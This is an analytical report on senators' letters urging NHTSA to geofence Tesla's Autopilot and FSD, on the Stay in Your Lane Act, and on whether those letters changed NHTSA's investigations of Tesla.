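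The senators also wrote that the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but cannot regulate carmakers, had "long recommended" that NHTSA restrict all driving systems to conditions in which they can operate safely. In October 2024 a dozen House Republicans and Democrats asked NHTSA to restrict where and when drivers can activate Autopilot, according to the Motorcycle Riders Foundation's *Congress To NHTSA* (2024). They were worried about Teslas hitting motorcyclists, cyclists and stopped emergency vehicles.

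### Defining a domain for FSD

A rule for Autopilot could start from Tesla's description of it as a highway system. FSD is harder to restrict because Tesla lets customers use it on any road, including city and residential streets, as TechYes' *Level 2 operational design domain markey bill* noted. If FSD's domain is nearly every road, a geofence based on that domain would exclude almost none.

Regulators could instead define the domain by weather, visibility and particular road features. The senators repeated their demand in the September 2025 letter about railway crossings, which are easy to map, so a car could use location data to hand control back before each one. A limit based on visibility is more difficult because the system must detect when something such as glare has impaired its cameras. In the crashes that led to its engineering analysis of FSD, NHTSA found that the system did not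 detect common conditions that impaired its cameras, or did not warn the driver until immediately before impact. A useful rule would have to test whether the system can detect these conditions, which makes it harder to write than a list of permitted roads.

European regulators have shown that an agency can set conditions for FSD in advance. *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep* (Popa, 2026) reports that the Dutch vehicle authority approved FSD in April 2026 under UN Regulation 171, after a process that took eighteen months and involved more than 400 requirements. Drivers there must complete a tutorial and pass a quiz before switching it on. But the assessment is confidential at Tesla's request, so outsiders can't judge how demanding it was. NHTSA would also need a different kind of rule, because American manufacturers certify their own cars.

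### Morrison's answer

In a written question in July 2025, Markey asked Jonathan Morrison, then the nominee to run NHTSA, whether the agency should require all driving automation systems, including partial ones like Autopilot, to stay on the roads and in the conditions their makers designed them for. Morrison had said at his hearing that regulation is appropriate once a technology is fully understood and the industry has reached a consensus. Markey argued that geofencing met both conditions.

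Morrison's reply, which the Senate Commerce Committee published, is the closest thing to an official answer. He wrote that Level 3 and Level 4 systems are inherently limited to their design domain. With driver assistance, he said, the human is responsible for driving at all times, and the manufacturer is responsible for countering foreseeable misuse. He wrote that the manufacturer's countermeasures "may include a combination of geofencing, driver monitoring, and other technologies" to assure proper use, and that failing to include them would be a safety risk under defect law.

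NHTSA needs no new legislation to act against a company that leaves foreseeable misuse unchecked, and Morrison accepted geofencing as a legitimate safeguard for a Level 2 system.

But he did not agree to require it. The words "may include" leave the choice to the manufacturer, so a company with effective driver monitoring could let its system run on any road. He did not say that a Level 2 system is defective just because it works outside its domain, and he did not respond to Markey's claim about consensus. He told Senator Gary Peters that automated driving systems would need performance requirements, but that category excludes Autopilot and FSD.

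There is a reasonable case for Morrison's position. A duty to prevent misuse covers drivers who are distracted on an approved highway, which geofencing would not, and it lets companies adopt better safeguards as they appear. But NHTSA has to establish whether each company's safeguards work, usually after people have crashed. The senators wanted a rule to supplement that slow process.

### Drivers asleep at the wheel

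Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi's letter of 9 September 2026 was about a failure of monitoring. He cited an NBC News investigation that found 43 videos appearing to show people asleep in the driver's seat of moving Teslas, 17 of them posted in 2026. NBC also found 13 citations issued to drivers in California. One owner told NBC that he sleeps while FSD is on, and said, according to Popa, "As it's gotten better, the taboo has fallen away."

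Some of the 43 videos of drivers apparently asleep in Teslas may be stunts, but any genuine ones show that a driver can stop supervising for long enough to be filmed. The videos cannot show how often drivers sleep across millions of cars. Some of the cars were apparently travelling at highway speed, and a geofence that allowed highways would not have stopped their drivers from using the system.

Electrek's *Congressman presses DOT on Tesla FSD after 43 sleeping-driver videos* reports that owners fool the cabin camera by wearing sunglasses, putting a doll's head or a photograph of themselves in front of the lens, or draping a banknote over it. Markey and Blumenthal had already asked Elon Musk, in a February 2022 letter published by the Office of Senator Richard Blumenthal, whether every Tesla with Autopilot or FSD had a monitoring system that restricted the features when the camera was covered.

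Krishnamoorthi put the question to the regulator instead. He asked whether NHTSA had evaluated the camera when something blocks it, when visibility is poor, or when drivers wear sunglasses or hats. He also asked:

- whether the agency knew of the videos and had assessed whether they pointed to a systemic problem;
- what Tesla had told it about how often drivers disengage and how well its safeguards work;
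- how many crashes involving inattentive or drowsy drivers using Autopilot or FSD it had identified since January 2024;
- what findings would lead it to conclude that Tesla's monitoring was a defect requiring a recall.

The last question is the most useful, because to answer it NHTSA would have to explain in advance what Morrison's standard means in practice. Tesla would then know what to aim for, and Congress could hold the agency to its answer.

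He also objected to a message that Tesla reportedly began showing drivers with a 2025 software update: "Drowsiness detected. Stay focused with FSD." The Office of Congressman Raja Krishnamoorthi quoted his complaint that the message encourages people to use FSD just when the car has detected that they may be less able to supervise it. Encouraging this is hard to reconcile with a manual that demands full attention. Tesla could argue that a drowsy driver is safer with FSD than without it, which may be true for a few minutes on the way to a rest stop. NHTSA had raised the same worry in questions to Tesla, filed under the agency's preliminary evaluation of FSD in poor visibility. It described promoting FSD to a drowsy or impaired driver as inconsistent with Tesla's manuals and the company's earlier statements to the agency.

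Tesla, NHTSA and the Department of Transportation did not immediately respond to Reuters' requests for comment on the letter, according to Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026).

### The Stay in Your Lane Act

Markey and Blumenthal had by then put their domain rule into a bill, the U.S. Senate's *Stay in Your Lane Act* (2025), which they introduced on 17 December 2025. It covers any system that steers and controls speed together on a sustained basis, including Level 2 systems. Each manufacturer would have to define the conditions in which its system is designed to function safely, send that definition to NHTSA and publish it word for word on its website. It would also have to prevent the system from operating outside those conditions, or face civil penalties. These duties would take effect 180 days after the bill became law.

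The bill lets manufacturers define the domain for each system, so NHTSA doesn't have to. Tesla could declare that FSD is designed for almost all roads without needing NHTSA's approval. However, the bill defines "safely" as presenting "no more than an inconsequential risk", which would give the agency grounds to challenge an implausible claim.

That definition, however, leaves unclear whether a Level 2 system has to be safe by itself or with a driver supervising it. If supervision counts, Tesla can argue that an attentive driver makes FSD safe nearly everywhere, and the bill changes little. Otherwise, it is hard to see where any Level 2 system could lawfully operate, since all of them rely on a human to catch their mistakes. Congress would need to settle this before the bill could do what its sponsors want.

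A competing House bill, the SELF DRIVE Act, would write the term "operational design domain" into federal law, but its definition of automated driving systems covers only Levels 3 to 5 and so leaves out Level 2, according to Sidley's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). The Stay in Your Lane Act was still with the Senate Commerce Committee in June 2026, and PolicySoup's *S. 3536 (119th) Congressional Activities* lists no action after its referral there.

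## Whether the letters changed what NHTSA did

A letter influenced NHTSA if the agency acted because of it, or acted sooner or more broadly than it otherwise would have. An investigation that opens a week after a letter shows influence only if staff were not about to open it anyway. Influence is more likely if the work had not begun before the letter, if NHTSA investigated what the senators had asked about, and if the agency rarely acts on Tesla when no senator has just written. NHTSA usually records what prompted an investigation, although officials might leave out a letter that only made them act sooner.

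The table lists eight investigations and upgrades since April 2021, each with the senators' most recent letter about Tesla's driving systems.

| NHTSA action | Opened | Stated grounds | Senators' last letter | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autopilot at emergency scenes | 13 August 2021 | Eleven crashes | Four months earlier | Upgraded June 2022 |
| Unexpected braking | 16 February 2022 | Owners' complaints | Eight days earlier, to Musk | Closed 29 June 2026 |
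| Autopilot engineering analysis | June 2022 | More crashes | Four months earlier, to Musk | Closed April 2024 |
| Autopilot recall query | 25 April 2024 | Crashes and tests after the recall | Seven days earlier | Apparently open |
| FSD in poor visibility | 17 October 2024 | Crash reports | Six months earlier | Upgraded March 2026 |
| Actually Smart Summon | 6 January 2025 | Complaints and media reports | Almost nine months earlier | Closed April 2026 |
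| FSD traffic violations | 7 October 2025 | Complaints, crash and media reports | Eight days earlier | Open in September 2026 |
| FSD visibility engineering analysis | 18 March 2026 | Findings of the 2024 evaluation | Almost six months earlier | Open in September 2026 |

### The Spring crash and the first Autopilot investigation

The senators' first letter could not have started the investigation of the crash in Spring, Texas, because NHTSA and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) were already investigating when they wrote it. In the text that Senator Blumenthal's office (2021) published, the senators welcomed those investigations and asked for a thorough inquiry and recommendations to prevent similar crashes. They wrote that Spring was the 28th Tesla crash under investigation at NHTSA and that they feared a pattern.

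Autopilot played no part in the crash. NTSB's *Electric Vehicle Run-off-Road Crash and Postcrash Fire* attributed it to the driver's speeding and loss of control while impaired by alcohol and two sedating antihistamines. The board found no use of Autopilot at any time while the driver owned the car, Shepardson and Jin (2023) reported. The crash was therefore a poor example of the problem that worried the senators, although they had not claimed to know its cause and had mentioned both the conflicting accounts and Musk's denial that Autopilot was on.

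NHTSA opened its broader Autopilot investigation that August, but it had begun the groundwork before the senators wrote. On 19 April, three days before their letter, NHTSA (2021) sent Tesla a request for information, misdated 2020 on its first page. It asked for crash and usage statistics, a history of Tesla's driver monitoring, and reconstructions of 14 crashes. Nine of the crashes involved emergency scenes and five inattentive drivers. The agency said it was not opening a formal investigation "at this time".

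The formal investigation covered about 765,000 cars. NHTSA's *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2021) lists eleven crashes in which Teslas hit vehicles at emergency scenes, injuring 17 people and killing one. Seven of the eleven locations were on the April list, though some of the dates differ. Two of the other crashes happened after April. Neither list included the crash in Spring, Texas.

The senators claimed little credit at the time. In a statement from Senator Markey's office (2021), they said the investigation should inform NHTSA's recommendations on fixes, "as we urged in April", which accurately described their request. The April letter may have encouraged NHTSA to turn its questions into a formal investigation, but new crashes in May and July gave it an obvious reason to do so.

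### Unexpected braking

The February 2022 letter about "phantom braking", in which a car brakes for no visible reason, went to Musk. NHTSA opened an investigation of the problem eight days later, but the senators knew the agency was already looking into it. They commended NHTSA for its "ongoing work to investigate" in a 3 February statement from Senator Markey's office (2022), and they wrote in the letter to Musk, published by the Office of Senator Richard Blumenthal, that the agency was reviewing complaints about phantom braking.

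Those complaints are enough to explain the investigation. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2022) counts 354 complaints over nine months from owners of 2021 and 2022 Model 3 and Model Y cars. The agency later attributed its decision to investigate to a surge in complaints that began in November 2021, about three months before the letter.

A letter could also influence NHTSA indirectly. NHTSA noticed that owners' complaints tended to coincide with public events, including a recall, press coverage and the opening of the investigation. A letter that makes the news could therefore prompt more owners to complain, and a rise in complaints can prompt an investigation. But a letter could not have started a surge in complaints that was already under way.

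The investigation ended without a recall after more than four years. By then it covered 695,000 cars and about 25,900 reports, none involving a collision. Drivers typically described losing 10 to 20 miles an hour over one to three seconds at highway speed. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) notes that Tesla released software updates in February and March 2022 and that reports fell to 19 in 2025. The agency closed the case because the demonstrated hazard was low, but said this was not a finding that no defect existed.

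### The June 2022 letter and the recall query

NHTSA had already upgraded its Autopilot investigation when Markey and Blumenthal wrote again on 15 June 2022. They asked the agency to use all its investigative and regulatory powers, a request so broad that almost any later action would have fit it. NHTSA began presenting its concerns about Autopilot to Tesla in October 2023, sixteen months after the letter, and the recall followed that December.

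The letter of 18 April 2024 looks more influential because NHTSA opened its recall query a week later and announced it the day after that. In a June 2026 press release, Senator Markey's office wrote that "shortly after the letter, NHTSA opened an investigation into Tesla's dangerous autopilot system." The timing is right, but the description is misleading because NHTSA had been investigating Autopilot since 2021. It was closing that case, and the new inquiry examined whether the December recall had fixed the defect.

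NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) cited crashes after the update and the agency's preliminary tests of updated cars. The agency had counted 20 such crashes: nine frontal collisions, six after a loss of grip and five in which the driver had accidentally cancelled the steering, according to NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024). Staff could hardly have gathered the crash data and tested the cars in the week after the letter arrived.

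NHTSA also had doubts about the design of the remedy. The remedy included a setting that cancelled Autopilot completely when a driver overrode the steering, rather than leaving cruise control on. Owners of recalled cars had to switch this setting on themselves and could switch it off again. The agency's testers found they could change it while driving. Tesla had also released separate updates to reduce hydroplaning crashes and high-speed collisions in turn lanes, and NHTSA wanted to know why the company had left them out of the recall.

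The query overlapped with one of the senators' concerns, since NHTSA planned to examine the use of Autopilot in environments it was not designed for. But this was already an issue in the recall, and the agency did not propose the general rule the senators wanted. On the day NHTSA announced the query, the senators called on the agency to "require Tesla to restrict its Autopilot feature to the roads it was designed for" (Reuters, *Two senators want US to order Tesla to restrict Autopilot use*, 2024). No closing document for the query has been found, so it is apparently still open after more than two years.

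### Railway crossings

The letter of 29 September 2025 is the most likely to have influenced NHTSA. Markey and Blumenthal cited an NBC News investigation in which at least six Tesla owners described crashes or near-collisions at railway crossings with FSD on. In one case, an Ohio driver's car went through a lowered crossing arm and skidded off the road near an oncoming train. The senators argued that such a mistake could kill train passengers and rail workers as well as the people in the car, and they asked for an immediate formal investigation (Senator Markey's office, 2025).

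Twelve days before the letter, NHTSA told NBC that it was aware of the incidents and had raised the problem with Tesla, according to Bloomberg Law's *NHTSA Raises Issue of Tesla FSD Failing at Rail Crossings* (2025). The senators called this response "deeply insufficient", and they had a point, since an informal conversation with a manufacturer does not commit the agency to an investigation. But the statement to NBC shows that NHTSA did not learn of the problem from the senators.

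Eight days after the letter, the agency opened an investigation of traffic violations by about 2.88 million cars equipped with FSD. It had identified 58 incidents, including 14 crashes that injured 23 people. Most involved cars that ran red lights or entered lanes meant for oncoming traffic. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) reports that investigators had also worked with the Maryland Transportation Authority and State Police on repeated incidents at one intersection in Joppa, and that Tesla had since acted to fix the problem there. At least some of this very likely happened before the letter. NHTSA cited three media reports, from MotorTrend, Business Insider and Forbes, but not the NBC story about crossings.

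The opening document mentions railway crossings only once, as an example of another place where violations might occur. Crossings are more prominent in the questions NHTSA sent Tesla on 3 December. *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025) names violations at crossings as one of four parts of the alleged defect. Tesla had to state whether each incident had occurred at a crossing and explain how FSD detects crossings.

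NHTSA's summary of its complaints and crash reports in the same request covers red lights, wrong-way driving and improper use of lanes, but not crossings. The agency therefore probably singled out crossings because of something other than the main pattern in its files. The reason may have been the letter, the NBC report or NHTSA's own discussions with Tesla. At most, the senators probably widened an investigation that was coming anyway, or brought it forward slightly.

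They claimed more than that on 9 October, when they said they were encouraged that NHTSA "has followed our call to investigate this rogue driving system" (Senator Markey's office, *NHTSA Opens Investigation into Tesla's Full-Self Driving System*, 2025). NHTSA did investigate, but the senators had asked for an investigation centred on crossings, and the agency included crossings in a broader inquiry. The senators had also urged NHTSA to consider restricting where FSD operates and making Tesla rename it, and the agency adopted neither idea.

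### What NHTSA did without a letter

NHTSA has often acted on Tesla when the senators had not written for months. In February 2023, eight months after their last letter, it pressed the company into recalling more than 360,000 cars with FSD. According to Senator Markey's office (2023), the senators called the recall "long overdue" and said they had long warned about flaws such as rolling stops. They had raised rolling stops with Musk in February 2022, but Tesla had already recalled that feature, and they cited the recall report in their letter.

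The investigation of FSD in poor visibility also began without prompting from the senators. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) attributed it to four crash reports that Tesla had filed under the Standing General Order, one of which described a pedestrian's death. A dozen House members wrote to NHTSA the same month, but their letter was about Autopilot.

The visibility case reached the engineering stage in March 2026, almost six months after the letter on crossings. Investigators had identified nine incidents and planned to examine six more. Tesla had started work on an update to the system that detects impaired cameras in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected only three of the nine incidents. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) adds that gaps in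 Tesla's data could have led to under-reporting. NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

NHTSA's January 2025 investigation of Actually Smart Summon, which moves a car through a parking area by phone app, followed complaints and media reports, according to the agency's *Crash incidents during Actually Smart Summon sessions* (2025). NTD's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla's Remote-Driving Feature, Citing Low Risk* (2026) reports that the agency closed the investigation after Tesla issued six software updates.

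Even so, the timing of the letters is not random. Counting the one to Musk, the senators sent six letters about these systems between April 2021 and June 2026, and three came seven or eight days before one of the eight actions in the table. If the dates were unrelated, the chance of a given letter falling that close would be about one in thirty:

8 actions × 8 days ÷ 1,881 days ≈ 3.4 percent

Three out of six is too many for coincidence, but the senators and NHTSA were following the same complaints, crashes and recalls, so they would tend to act at about the same time even if neither influenced the other. The senators were also often reacting to the agency. They sent the June 2022 letter on the day NHTSA published crash data, and their letter about crossings cites NHTSA's visibility investigation.

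An NHTSA investigation that begins soon after a senators' letter was not necessarily prompted by it. On 22 June 2026, about a week after the senators' latest letter, NHTSA said it was investigating a Tesla that had hit a house in Katy, Texas, and killed a 76-year-old woman. The crash happened on 19 June, after the senators had written, and the driver was reportedly using driver assistance. NHTSA has opened nearly 50 such special crash investigations involving Teslas since 2016, according to The Straits Times' *Tesla crash under investigation in US* (2026). The NTSB is also investigating the Katy crash.

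### Whether NHTSA replied

No published reply from NHTSA to any of the five letters is known, including the answers the senators requested by 20 October 2025 and early July 2026. The agency may have replied privately, since neither side has to publish such correspondence. The investigation it opened in October 2025 partly addressed the letter on crossings, but the senators had also asked for a written account of its plans and a timeline.

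NHTSA's only known response to the June 2026 letter is the brief acknowledgement Kirkham reported in *US senators ask for review of Tesla's 'Full Self-Driving' safety data*. The senators had asked whether NHTSA had requested the data behind Tesla's safety claims, which public information already partly answered. In its December 2025 questions about traffic violations, the agency had demanded monthly figures for the miles driven with FSD on and off. But it asked only for crashes related to those violations, which is not enough to check a claim about all crashes.

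Morrison's answers before his confirmation remain the most detailed response the senators have received from anyone chosen to lead the agency.

A formal defect petition would have put NHTSA under a stronger obligation than a letter does. Any interested person can file one, and the agency has 120 days to grant or deny it. On 9 October 2026, NHTSA opened a file on a petition alleging that Tesla's driverless Robotaxis speed through active school zones. *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones* (Lambert, 2026) reports that the petition cited three social media videos and four incidents, with no crashes. NHTSA estimates that about 1,000 vehicles are affected and must decide by about 21 January 2027 whether to investigate. It had also recently issued a Special Order, a compulsory demand for information, about Tesla's certification of the Cybercab.
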